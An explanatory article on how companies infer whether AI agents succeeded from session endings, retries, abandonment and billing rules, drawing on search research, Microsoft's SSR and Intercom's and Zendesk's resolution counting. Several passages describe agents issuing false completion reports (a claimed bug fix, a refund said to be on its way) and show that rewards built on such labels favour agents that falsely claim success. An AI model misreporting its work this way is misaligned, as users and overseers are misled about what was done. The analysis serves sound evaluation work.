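# Session endings, retries and abandonment as signs of whether an AI agent succeeded

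## What a session log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, editing files, running commands or changing a booking, and then report what it has done. Companies that run agents want to know how often the work succeeds, because they use the success rate to compare versions of a product and sometimes to train the model. They seldom find out directly, since most users never rate an answer and the company does not see whether a repaired program still runs a week later. Instead, companies infer success or failure from the behaviour they can see, such as whether users leave, ask again, interrupt, complain, or keep the code.

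In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent why customers of a web shop keep getting logged out. The agent reads some files, edits one, runs a command and writes that it has fixed the bug. The developer closes the window eleven seconds later.

According to GitHub's documentation, its command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, passes a record of each session to any script a developer attaches to it. The record contains a session identifier, timestamps, the user's prompt, each tool call with its result, and one of five reasons the session ended (complete, error, abort, timeout or user exit). None of the five reasons is about the customers' logins. Claude Code can export a more detailed record to the organisation that uses it, with accepted and rejected edits, commits (saved changes to a code base) and minutes of active use. Its maker, Anthropic, lists a "success" field in that record,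 but the field applies to a single tool call. If the agent edits the wrong line and the editing tool runs without an error, the value is still "true". By default, the export also hides the text of prompts and answers, so an employer who keeps the default settings can see the length of the agent's final message but not its content.

### Five states behind one silent ending

The log of the web shop session has a *silent ending*, meaning that the user sends nothing after the agent's last message. There are at least five possible explanations. The bug may be gone. The developer may have tried the page, seen the same fault and given up on the agent. The developer may have believed a false report from the agent. The developer may also have left for a meeting, or taken the problem, half solved or fully solved, to another tool.

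Users often seem to give up without saying so. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. The most common pattern it found among the failures was what they call "the walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end.

Misled users are harder to find in a log. A user who trusts a *false completion report* (an agent's statement that work is done or verified when it is not) leaves believing the same thing as a user whose problem is solved, and so behaves the same way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session that nearly ended this way. A user reported missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because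 the agent's code discarded every database instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. If the user had closed the window before restarting, the log would have ended like the log of a successful repair.

For the remaining two states, the best evidence comes from web search, where companies were studying departures well before chatbots. In a study described in *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), searchers gave their reasons as they abandoned a search, and one in five of these departures were unrelated to satisfaction. *Why users switch* (Guo, White and colleagues, 2011) lists dissatisfaction among the reasons people change search engines, along with wider coverage, a wish to verify what they had found, preference and accident. Similarly, a developer who pastes an agent's fix into a second agent may well be verifying a fix that works.

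### Where a session stops, and other terms

A *session* is a run of exchanges between one user and one system. Logs rarely contain an explicit ending, so the analyst decides where a session stops, usually after some period of inactivity. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) close a search session after 30 minutes, which they call a standard industry convention. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, also started from 30 minutes, and its main conclusions held when sessions were recounted at 60 and 90 minutes. The convention fits agents less well because they can send several queries at once. The method in *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) therefore groups queries by topic as well as by time and uses a 10-minute cutoff.

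The rule for where one session ends and the next begins can change the apparent outcome. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, analysed 4,393 sessions with SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their team operates. They treated each conversation as a session. When users came back, the median gap was nine minutes after a failed session and 18.2 hours after a successful one. A rule that starts a new session only after 30 minutes of inactivity would join most of the quick returns to the failed session, so a silent ending would appear as a session with a second request.

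*Abandonment* means that the user leaves without taking the action the product counts as success, such as clicking a search result. It does not necessarily mean failure. A *retry* is a second request for the same thing, made by pressing a "regenerate" button or rewording the question. A *follow-up message* is anything the user writes after the agent has answered or reported, such as a complaint, a question or a new task. *Pushback* is a follow-up message that corrects or rejects the work or reports that it failed. Interrupting the agent for any of these reasons is also pushback.

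A session's *outcome label* is the final verdict of success or failure, assigned by a person or an automated system. The *observation window* is how long the system waits for the user to complain or return before it fixes that label. If the company trains a model on these labels, it converts them into a *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase by changing the model's behaviour. In the simplest scheme, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

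Every signal that goes into such a label has more than one reading.

| Signal in the log | It may mean the work succeeded | It may mean the work failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the agent's last message | The user got what was needed | The user gave up, or believed a false report |
| The same request again | The user wants another version to compare | The first answer was useless |
| A follow-up message | The user is moving on to the next step | The user is correcting the agent |
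| An interruption | The user has already seen enough | The agent was on the wrong track |
| A return the next day | The user likes the tool | The old problem is back |
| A move to another tool | The user is checking a good answer | The user has lost patience |
| The user commits the code | The code works | The user did not test it |

### Four ways to attach a label

A timeout rule takes the least work to apply. If the user neither writes nor returns during the observation window, a program records the session as a success. The rule needs no text, so it works even on exports that hide every message. But silence is not equally common after good and bad sessions. Ren and Ahn argue that users who fail silently are the first to leave, so a company cannot count an unseen outcome as a success. They mark a session with no return inside the window as "censored", the statistical term for a case whose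 outcome lies beyond the period of observation. Among sessions with a single exchange, 28.5% remained censored.

Return visits are not a reliable sign of success either. In the SharpInsight log, users returned within seven days more often after failure (79.1%) than after success (60.4%), so judging by returns would make a failing agent look better than a working one. Many of those users had come back to ask for the same thing. When Ren and Ahn excluded these repeat requests, the return rates were 47.5% after failure and 55.7% after success, with overlapping margins of error.

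A company that can read the messages may prefer a rule based on the user's words. Repetition is the easiest sign to look for. In the same log, users repeated the request in their next message after 51.5% of failed turns, compared with 12.6% of successful ones. But the failed turns were ones that delivered no answer at all, which any user can see, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether users also repeat requests after wrong answers that look right. The rule also missed more than half of the repeats that a language model found.

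Complaints take more interpretation. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, has written instructions for telling pushback from other messages. Doubting a choice the agent made counts as pushback, but asking for an explanation or supplying information the agent could not have had does not. A language model applies these instructions, which require it to consider what the agent had just done as well as the tone of the message, so even a "rule" about words may depend on a model's interpretation.

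A log can show a complaint only if the user writes one. Potts and Sudhof found that users gave no overt sign of trouble in 79% of failed conversations. Another 12% showed only overt signs, and the rest were mixed. The data date from 2023 and 2024, and most of the conversations had only one user message, so they contain no reply in which the user could complain. Among longer conversations, the share with no overt sign fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also ran 2,000 of the old prompts through newer models and found far fewer failures, most of them still without an overt sign. The rerun is good evidence that answers have improved, but because it also used single exchanges, it is weak evidence about how often today's users complain.

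An *LLM judge*, a language model that decides from the transcript whether the task succeeded, can also label silent sessions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes instructions for one. The judge receives the conversation, a summary of tool calls and any information about commits. It must state the best case for success and the best case for failure, choose between them, and rate its uncertainty from 0 to 100. It is also instructed to consider whether the agent resolved the request and whether the session ended cleanly or abruptly, and to "Weigh the ending heavily." The web shop session ends with a tidy message about a fixed bug. Yang and colleagues warn that LLM judges can give credit for confident closing language, and a judge with these instructions seems vulnerable to that error. The label is also only a first pass, and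 only the sessions it flags get a closer review, so a convincing false report may never get one.

Models can judge sessions more consistently when they only note particular events and a fixed rule decides the verdict. Ren and Ahn compared two models on 107 sessions. When each model gave its verdict directly, their agreement was 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When the models noted only events such as a repeated request, and the rule turned those notes into a verdict, agreement rose to 0.81. Two models can still agree on a wrong label, particularly if the transcript lacks the fact that would reveal the error.

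A judge can also rate only recorded sessions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) had a model rate the success of each session in *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding sessions, from 0 to 100. The mean was 73.2. They calculate that it would drop to 65.9 if a tenth of all sessions were missing because users had abandoned them, and each would have scored zero.

The remaining method is to wait and see what happens to the agent's work after the session. For code, this can mean checking whether a pull request (a proposed change to a project) was merged, or measuring *code survival*, the share of the agent's code that remains in what the developer finally commits or merges. These outcomes don't depend on the agent's own claim of success, but data on them is scarce. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had about 152,000 stretches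 of agent work, each running from a user's request to the agent's finish, and could attach a survival figure to 4% of them and a merge result to 6%. A merge can also mislead, because several conversations may contribute to one pull request and a developer may fix the agent's code by hand before merging it.

In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. The company could neither observe what happened to the work afterwards nor ask the users, so it used a model's verdict and then a stricter label, "verified success", which also requires the transcript to show a matching commit, passing tests, or the user's explicit confirmation. Among software workers' sessions that produced code, 89% counted as at least a partial success and 34% as a verified one. The gap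 arises partly because the stricter label excludes partial successes and partly because some good work left no such evidence. The stricter label also depends partly on how readily users confirm success. Managers had the highest verified rate of the large occupational groups, and Anthropic notes that they may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

### A count of 1,000 sessions

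To see how a simple rule can mislabel sessions, suppose a company counts every silent ending as a success and every session with a reply as a failure. Suppose also that it has 1,000 sessions and the true outcome of each is known. The agent solves the problem in 700, fails and admits it in 100, and fails but claims success in 200.

| What happened | User leaves silently | User replies |
|---|---|---|
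| Solved | 560 | 140, all with a new request |
| Failed, and the agent admits it | 30 | 70 |
| Failed, and the agent claims success | 120 | 80, having noticed |
| Total | 710 | 290 |

The company labels 710 sessions as successes, but 150 of them failed. It labels the other 290 as failures, but in 140 of those the agent solved the problem and the user had more work for it. In total, 290 of the 1,000 sessions are mislabeled, or 29%.

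The company reports a 71% success rate when the true rate is 70%, because the number of failures labeled as successes is close to the number of successes labeled as failures. Someone who checked only the overall rate would conclude that the labeling rule works, but training uses the label on each session, including the wrong ones.

Suppose the company then improves its rule so that only pushback counts against the agent, and a new request no longer does. The 140 solved sessions are now labeled correctly, and the share of wrong labels falls to 15%. But measured success rises to 85%, fifteen points above the true rate, because all the remaining errors count failures as successes. These errors are the 150 users who left with their problem unsolved. Under either rule, 30% of the failures the agent admitted are labeled as successes, compared with 60% of those it falsely claimed to have solved.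 A reward based on these labels would therefore favor a failing agent that claimed success over one that admitted failure.

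## Web search: users who leave without clicking

For years, search engines answered queries with a list of links, and users had to click one to get the information, so engineers treated a click as a sign of success. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) explains that search companies used clicks to train the software that ranks results and to choose between competing versions of it. They treated a missing click as a sign of dissatisfaction, especially if the user also didn't try another query.

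But a click shows only that a result looked promising. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) describes a user who searched for an accident in Greenfield, Minnesota, opened a result and stayed away from the search engine for 36 seconds. Earlier research had linked visits of more than 30 seconds with satisfaction. The page, however, described an accident from 2010, and the user was probably looking for one that had happened the day before the search. The user then searched again for the same thing, with a more detailed query.

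### Good abandonment

By 2009 search engines had begun to show weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers on the results page. Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate has no reason to click. Li and colleagues at Google used the term *good abandonment* for searches where the results page meets the user's need, so the user leaves without clicking or refining the query.

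To estimate how often the results page itself answered an abandoned query, the researchers drew 3,600 abandoned queries from one week of Google's logs in autumn 2008, covering phones and PCs in three countries. A query counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. The logs did not record what users had wanted, so the researchers judged each query by hand. They first decided, from the query alone, whether an ideal results page could have answered it. If so, they checked whether Google's actual page had. The query "taxi fare nyc from la guardia" passed the first check but failed the second, because Google's page did not give the fare. "Myspace.com" failed the first check, since the user presumably wanted the site itself.

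The table gives the share of abandoned queries that passed the first check, including doubtful cases.

| Country | Phone | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper bounds. Google's actual pages clearly or possibly answered 70% of the phone queries that passed and 56% of the PC queries. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) cites the resulting US estimates as 36% of abandoned queries on phones and 14.3% on PCs. So most abandonments in the 2008 sample were probably not good ones, but too many were good to treat every abandonment as a failure, particularly on phones.

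The researchers could also misjudge what a user wanted. For example, one of them was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui", the name of one of the teams, just to find out what the letters stood for. The researcher read the answer on the results page and put the phone away. Under the study's rules, this counted as a search for a university's website, which a results page cannot satisfy.

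In *Why Don't You Click*, a laboratory study by Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), 18 students looked at search results one at a time, chose whether to click, and later rated how useful each result had been. They rated 47% of the results they had not clicked as useless and 24% as very useful. They also rated almost a third of the results they had clicked as useless. The researchers deliberately chose queries that often need no click, so the percentages do not apply to search in general.

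### Reworded queries as a sign of struggle

When users don't click, the time they spend on the results page is hard to interpret, because a long stay may mean that they are reading the answer or that they cannot find it. Williams and colleagues found no significant correlation between this time and satisfaction on phones. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva, 2021) tested whether mouse movements could distinguish good abandonment from bad, using 107 abandoned searches that users had rated, 77 as good and 30 as bad. The best model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a weak result from a small sample, but it beats the usual assumption that every abandonment is bad, which scored 0.5.

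The user's next query is more informative than whether they clicked. *Beyond Clicks* proposes a simple rule that if the user enters a similar query within about five minutes, the previous one failed. The paper tests this rule and more elaborate versions against annotators' judgments of whether the first query in each of about 6,000 consecutive pairs had satisfied the user. Counting any click as success matched the annotators' judgments 39% of the time. Requiring the user to stay on the clicked page for at least 50 seconds raised this to 61%. A model that used no click data and predicted only whether the next query was a rewording reached 79%, and a model that used both kinds of evidence reached 84%.

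However, every query in that test was followed by another query. In a larger log, this was true of only about two thirds of queries. A user who gives up after one attempt leaves no rewording to detect. The sample also excludes everyone who clicked, found the answer and stopped searching, which helps to explain why clicks did so badly.

Users can also reword their queries when their searches are succeeding. Someone looking up the heights of ten celebrities will type ten nearly identical queries in quick succession and may be satisfied every time. Hassan, White and colleagues (2014), in *Struggling or Exploring?*, had people judge 3,000 long Bing sessions, each with at least three different queries on one subject. The judges thought that 40% of the users were exploring a topic, 36% were struggling to find something specific, and 23% were exploring with some difficulty. Exploring and struggling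 users made similar numbers of queries (4.50 and 4.36 on average), but struggling users kept returning to the terms of their first query, while exploring users moved away from them.

A little under half of the struggling sessions still ended in full success, so struggling alone doesn't show that a search failed. *Beyond Clicks* also includes search tasks that users rated as they finished. Users succeeded in 90% of the tasks that took one query and 71% of those that took five. Repeated searching is therefore a reason to suspect failure, but counting every five-query task as a failure would misclassify most of them.

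### How Microsoft's Session Success Rate works

AI-written answers have made missing clicks harder to interpret. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults. The news site The Decoder reported that users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. They also ended their session more often when a summary appeared (26% against 16%). The summaries may have answered their questions, but the figures would look the same if users had given up, or if Google shows summaries mainly for questions that need no click.

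*Session Success Rate* (SSR) is Microsoft's attempt to tell these cases apart. Hwang and colleagues built it for controlled experiments, in which a company shows two versions of its search engine to randomly chosen groups of users. Trained judges reviewed a sample of sessions, each of which ended after the usual 30 minutes of inactivity. They saw the queries, the clicks, what was visible on the page and for how long, and a video recording of the whole search. Each query and each session received at least two judgments. Microsoft then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from log signals alone, because it has no videos of live traffic.

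The model uses different signals for clicked and abandoned queries. After a click, the signs of success are a long stay on the destination page, little scanning of the results, and no later rewording of the query that suggests struggle. A short visit followed by more signs of struggle suggests failure. For an abandoned query, the signs of success are that the user spent meaningful time on the results page without scanning far down it, did not scroll down immediately, and did not reword the query in a way that suggests struggle. The model combines these signals, so a long stay on the results page counts differently if the user also scrolled through all the results and then searched again.

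The score for a session is the average of the predictions for its queries:

SSR = (ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷₙ) / n

n is the number of queries in the session, and each ŷ is the model's prediction for one query, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose a user searches for "train strike" and finds only old news. The user adds "tomorrow" and clicks a page that does not help, then adds a city name and reads the answer on the results page. The predictions are 0, 0 and 1, so the session scores 1/3.

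Of the three rules Hwang and colleagues tried, averaging matched the judges best, though 1/3 may seem low for a user who did find the answer. The other two rules counted a session as successful if any query succeeded or if the last one did, and either would give this session a 1. Averaging ignores the order of the queries, so a user who succeeds on the first and then fails twice also scores 1/3.

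### What the judges found, and what the model misses

The judges considered 1,008 of 1,895 abandoned queries successful (53.2%) and 325 of 5,009 clicked queries unsuccessful (6.5%). Dan and Davison's survey of earlier research, *Measuring and Predicting Search Engine Users' Satisfaction*, gives a much lower success rate for abandoned searches, roughly 30%. Microsoft's percentages don't estimate the rates in ordinary traffic, because the company deliberately oversampled difficult sessions, especially those on phones and those with several queries. It is hard to guess which way this skews the abandonment figure, because phone sessions probably raise the share of abandoned queries that succeed, while sessions with repeated attempts probably lower it.

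Hwang and colleagues measure the model mainly by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model labels correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5. On abandoned queries, an earlier rule scored 0.45, and the new model scores 0.68.

At that level, the model is wrong about roughly 600 of the 1,895 abandoned queries. Hwang and colleagues do not break these errors down by type. If the model errs equally often on successful and failed searches, it counts about 280 failed searches as successes and about 320 successful ones as failures. The model can therefore help compare large groups of users, but its label for any one abandoned query is unreliable.

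The model's overall results are less impressive than its gain on abandoned queries. Hwang and colleagues reject the plain click rule, which treats every click as a success and every abandonment as a failure, as a baseline because it gives every abandoned query the same label. Based on their counts, the rule would label 80.7% of all queries correctly, against 81.0% for the model. The rule's balanced accuracy would be slightly higher than the model's, at 0.78 against 0.75. The model labels many more abandoned queries correctly but seems to make more mistakes on clicked ones.

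The model still has an advantage in experiments. If Microsoft adds an answer box that gives users what they used to click for, the click rule will count many more searches as failures. A model that can recognise even some good abandonment will count fewer of those searches as failures.

### Experiments in which clicks and good abandonment disagreed

Hwang and colleagues describe two experiments of this kind. In one, a new ranking model improved the click measures, but the predicted rate of good abandonment fell and SSR showed no significant improvement overall. In the other, a change to the ranking weights made an older click measure worse, but predicted good abandonment rose and longer-term use did not contradict that result. In both cases, the team chose to investigate further instead of immediately launching or rejecting the change. That decision seems sensible, but Hwang and colleagues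 publish no effect sizes, and the good abandonment figures are predictions from a model with the error rate described above.

They used Sessions per User, the number of separate sessions each user starts during an experiment, as an independent check. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains why Bing came to rely on this metric. A bug in one experiment gave users very poor results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Queries rose because users had to search again, and revenue rose because the advertisements looked more relevant beside the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that a search engine should aim for fewer queries per task, as long as users complete the task, and more sessions per user, because satisfied users come back.

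Hwang and colleagues compared SSR with Sessions per User in 12 experiments. SSR moved significantly in the same direction as Sessions per User in seven, showed no significant movement in four, and moved in the opposite direction in one. The measures agreed in six of the seven experiments that changed the ranking or presentation of results. In the other five, which included broader changes to the interface or to advertising, they agreed in one, disagreed in one, and gave no clear result in three. These results give reasonable support for using SSR to judge ranking changes, but very little for using it elsewhere.

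Microsoft also selected only experiments in which Sessions per User had changed significantly, so the comparison cannot show whether SSR is right when the older measure doesn't change. This matters because, across about 4,000 other experiments, SSR changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as Sessions per User, which allowed Microsoft to test changes on fewer users. Sessions per User is itself an inference from behaviour, and as the SharpInsight users showed, people may also come back because the first attempt failed.

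### Limits of the judges and the signals

Microsoft's judges watched the searchers but did not ask them anything, so the labels behind SSR are inferences from behaviour. Other judges have found such decisions difficult. When Williams and colleagues paid people to rate abandoned phone searches, the first two judges agreed on 73% of the queries, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Misled users are also a problem, because a searcher who believes a false statement on the results page will probably stay a while, scroll little and not search again, and the model classifies that pattern as good abandonment.

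A new page design can also change the signals without changing how many users succeed. Suppose Microsoft puts a long AI answer at the top of the page, and users have to scroll down immediately to read the useful part. The model uses immediate scrolling after an abandoned query as evidence of failure, so it could report more failures even if more users were finding what they needed. Microsoft does not use SSR when a change affects whether the necessary signals are available, and it runs automatic checks for signals missing from one version of the page. Those checks won't detect that users are now scrolling for a different reason, so Microsoft has to have people review new sessions to find that out.

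## Customer service agents: silence billed as a resolution

In customer service, misjudging an abandoned conversation can affect what a business is charged, whereas an abandoned search that Microsoft's model misjudges only affects an average. Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin, which answers customers' questions by chat, email and phone on behalf of other businesses. Intercom charges those businesses for each conversation it counts as a success, and most of these successes seem to be conversations in which the customer stopped responding.

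Intercom renamed itself Fin, after its AI agent, in 2026, shortly before Salesforce (2026) agreed to buy it for about $3.6 billion, but its help pages still use the old name. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* argues that the price of an AI agent should follow its value, so a business should pay only when Fin solves a customer's problem. To charge this way, Intercom needs a rule for deciding which problems Fin has solved.

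### How Fin counts a resolution

The rule applies only after Fin has given an actual answer, so a reply to a greeting does not count. Intercom recognises two kinds of resolution. In a *confirmed resolution*, the customer replies with something like "That helped". In an *assumed resolution*, the customer leaves without asking for more help. For businesses that use Fin with another company's help desk software, the observation window is 24 hours of silence after the last answer, according to Fin's pricing page. Intercom charges $0.99 for either kind of resolution, and only once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers.

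If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help after those 24 hours, Intercom deducts the resolution, even if the billing period has ended.

According to Intercom's help page, a customer who is frustrated with an answer and just leaves also counts as an assumed resolution, and Intercom bills for it. But if Fin detects the frustration, it passes the conversation to a human, and Intercom does not charge for that escalation. The company advises businesses to set up escalation rules so that Fin passes on more of these conversations. Fin can detect frustration only if the customer shows it, though, and Potts and Sudhof found no overt sign of trouble in most of the failed conversations they studied.

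| How the conversation ends | Intercom's label | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fin answers and the customer writes "Ok thanks" | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| Fin answers and the customer says nothing more | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Fin answers and a frustrated customer leaves without a word | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Fin detects frustration and brings in a human | Escalation | None |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer says nothing more | Abandoned | None |
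| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Resolution deducted | None |

Some less common cases are harder to defend. For phone calls, Intercom charges $1.99 per resolution and counts one whenever the caller has received at least one answer and the call then ends for any reason. That includes a call that ends because the caller's battery dies after the first answer. Some businesses also have Fin collect details from customers who ask for a human. If the customer stops replying at that point, Intercom bills the conversation as resolved, although it promises on the same help page not to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human.

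Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought in early 2026 that confirmed resolutions occur at about 30 to 40% of the rate of assumed ones. If so, silent endings make up between 71% and 77% of all billed resolutions. Reid defends counting them because people who get their answer usually leave without thanking a bot. This is surely true of many customers, and a company that billed only for confirmed resolutions would not be paid for a lot of good work.

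Confirmed resolutions can also be wrong, because a model has to interpret the customer's reply. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) gives the example of a customer with a locked card. Fin explained that only a human could unlock it, offered to transfer the customer, and asked whether that was what the customer was looking for. The customer answered "Yes please", and the language model Intercom used at the time to classify replies labeled this as positive feedback on the answer. Intercom tested that model on 5,000 replies, using a stronger model's labels as the reference. About 14% of the replies the original model had labeled positive were not positive by that reference.

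### Silence after an answer and silence after a question

When a customer goes quiet, the label Intercom records depends on the form of Fin's last message. Intercom records a resolution if Fin gave an answer, but records no resolution and sends no bill if Fin asked a clarifying question, such as which order the customer meant.

The distinction makes sense because a question alone can't solve the customer's problem, but it means Intercom can earn money from a bad guess and nothing from a good question that the customer ignores. Suppose 100 customers send Fin a vague request. If Fin guesses what they mean, it is right half the time. If it asks first, 20 customers leave, and it answers 90% of the remaining 80 correctly. In either case, half of the customers who get a wrong answer leave silently and the other half ask for more help.

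| | Fin guesses | Fin asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves when Fin asks the question | 0 | 20 |
| Gets a correct answer | 50 | 72 |
| Gets a wrong answer and leaves silently | 25 | 4 |
| Gets a wrong answer and asks for more help | 25 | 4 |
| Resolutions that Intercom bills | 75 | 76 |

Asking first helps 22 more customers but adds only one resolution to the bill. If 30 customers instead of 20 left when asked the question, guessing would bring in more money (75 resolutions against about 67) while helping 13 fewer people. These numbers are invented, and Intercom's page about Apex 2.0, the model that now writes Fin's answers, lists asking for clarification "instead of guessing" as a feature. Still, a company that watched only its resolution rate might not notice that guessing was hurting its customers.

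### A wrong answer and an email three days later

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks Fin whether the shop takes back opened headphones. Fin says that it does, within 60 days, but the shop never takes them back. The customer believes the answer and closes the chat. After 24 hours of silence, the conversation becomes an assumed resolution, and the shop owes Intercom $0.99.

On Thursday the customer fills in the returns form, and the shop refuses to take the headphones back. If the customer complained in the old chat window, Intercom would deduct the resolution and the label would then be right. Instead, the customer emails the shop's support address, which starts a new conversation. evidueMaker (2026) pointed out in the Intercom user forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* that nothing connects such an email to the original chat. The first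 conversation therefore stays marked as resolved, and the shop still pays for it.

The record can become even less accurate if Fin also handles the shop's email. If it now gives the correct answer and the disappointed customer does not reply, Intercom counts a second resolution and charges another $0.99. The log then lists two successful conversations, although the same customer had to ask the question twice because the first answer was misleading.

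A business can look for these cases itself. A participant in evidueMaker's thread described how to export the conversations that Fin resolved, match them by email address or phone number to contacts on every other channel, and flag any that came within 72 hours of the resolution. The headphones email would fall within that limit. The participant also suggested repeating the count with a seven-day limit and reading a sample of the matches, since some customers will have written about something new. Nobody in the thread reported a rate from such a comparison.

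### Zendesk's verified and contained resolutions

Zendesk, which also sells help desk software with AI agents, waits longer than Intercom and then has a language model read the conversation. On May 18, 2026, Zendesk divided the results into three tiers, only one of which counts against the allowance of resolutions a business pays for.

| Tier | What happened | Uses the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted escalation | The AI agent helped, for instance by collecting details, but a human finished the job | No |
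| Contained resolution | The customer did not follow up for 72 hours, but the conversation failed the model's check | No |
| Verified resolution | The customer did not follow up for 72 hours, and the conversation passed the model's check | Yes |

With this check, silence alone no longer triggers a charge. Suppose a customer asks about returning opened headphones, the agent replies with the rules for unopened ones, and the customer gives up and leaves. Intercom's rule counts this as an assumed resolution, but a model that reads the text can detect that the reply didn't answer the question. Zendesk would then classify the conversation as contained and not charge the business for it.

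In the original example, though, the agent's reply addresses the question clearly and politely but gives the wrong answer. Unless the model that checks the conversation also has access to the shop's returns policy, it has no basis for flagging the error, and the conversation will probably count as a verified resolution. The word "verified" slightly overstates the check, because nobody has compared the answer with the policy or asked the customer.

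The longer window may not help this customer either. Zendesk's 72 hours run until Thursday morning, so an early email could arrive in time. But under Zendesk's rules before it introduced the tiers, one person's visits through different channels counted as separate interactions. If they still do, the email would not change the chat's label.

A text check has a more serious weakness when the agent can act as well as answer. Fin can cancel a subscription or issue a refund if the business allows it. Another participant in evidueMaker's thread described a customer who leaves happy because Fin has written that a refund is on its way, whether or not the refund went through. If it did not, Fin's message is a false completion report, and a model that reads only the text cannot detect it. The customer may also write "thanks", which would change the resolution from assumed to confirmed.

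The same participant recommended comparing each resolved conversation in which Fin had triggered an action with the record that the action should have changed. For refunds, this is a much better test than reading the conversation, because the payment system shows whether the money left the account. The test can't be used in the headphones case, because Fin only answered a question and there is no transaction to look up.

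### What businesses found when they checked

Most of the public evidence on how often assumed resolutions are wrong comes from a few posts on Intercom's forum. Wright (2026), a Fin user, reported in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* that many of the conversations assumed resolved at their company were not, usually where the question was complex or personal. Wright added an escalation rule so that a human would take over whenever a customer went quiet, but Fin then stopped answering even basic questions and sent everything to the support team. Wright therefore expected to have to read the closed conversations by hand.

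A year earlier, bosbeest (2025) reported in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that Fin took part in 40 conversations over four weeks and marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that it had not solved nine of those. By that judgment, Fin resolved seven conversations, or 17.5% instead of 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, which does not match its counts.) Bosbeest proposed that a conversation should no longer count as resolved by Fin once an employee replies to the customer. Intercom had announced at an event that it would stop billing for such conversations, but withdrew the announcement as a mistake. Under Intercom's current rules, a resolution still counts if an employee steps in after Fin has answered, unless the customer has asked for more help.

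A third user, posting in evidueMaker's thread, had a much better experience. The user had audited Fin's resolutions several times at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month, and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. In most of those, the user thought Fin had given a good answer that the customer either didn't follow or didn't like. Some of these customers had come back through another channel and immediately asked for a human. The user attributed most of these cases to the customer and accepted them as a normal part of doing business.

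Bosbeest's nine in 16 can't be compared directly with the handful in 2,000, because Bosbeest's sample is tiny and the 2,000 conversations include ones that Fin never resolved. The two users may also mean different things by "resolved". A customer who gets correct instructions and can't follow them still has the problem, but the auditor seems to count the answer as good. The reports may also be biased in both directions. People are more likely to post when something has gone wrong, and evidueMaker and at least one other participant were developing products to audit conversations. But an audit that starts from Fin's own conversations can miss customers who later complained elsewhere. The posts show that false resolutions happen and that some companies find few of them, but they don't support any estimate of the usual rate.

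### From billing to training

A wrong label costs a business 99 cents. It can also change how Fin answers, because Intercom uses resolutions both to choose and to train its models, according to its own publications.

The choice of models is the better documented of the two. *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (Patel, 2025) describes how Intercom replaced the model that finds relevant help articles. The company compared the old and new versions in controlled experiments, with the resolution rate as its main measure. Reid told Chain of Thought that Intercom tests every new model this way. It wants assumed resolutions to go up, but it also checks that confirmed resolutions don't go down and that the ratio between the two stays roughly constant. Reid said the purpose is to avoid "building a deflection machine", an agent that gets rid of customers without helping them.

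One of Intercom's own experiments shows why this precaution is needed. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) reports that when the company delayed Fin's answers by 5 to 20 seconds in a tenth of conversations, the resolution rate rose by up to two percentage points, although the answers were no better. Most of the rise came from assumed resolutions, as Intercom had expected, because people who get tired of waiting leave, and Fin's answer still arrives after they have gone. Tabacof notes that customers may not have read an answer that Fin delivered.

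But confirmed resolutions also rose, by about 0.4 points with the longer delays, and negative feedback did not increase. Tabacof's best explanation is that people value an answer more when it seems to have taken some effort. A model that was slower but no better would have passed the test that confirmed resolutions must not fall. Intercom now corrects for delay when it compares models, and has made Fin faster since the experiment.

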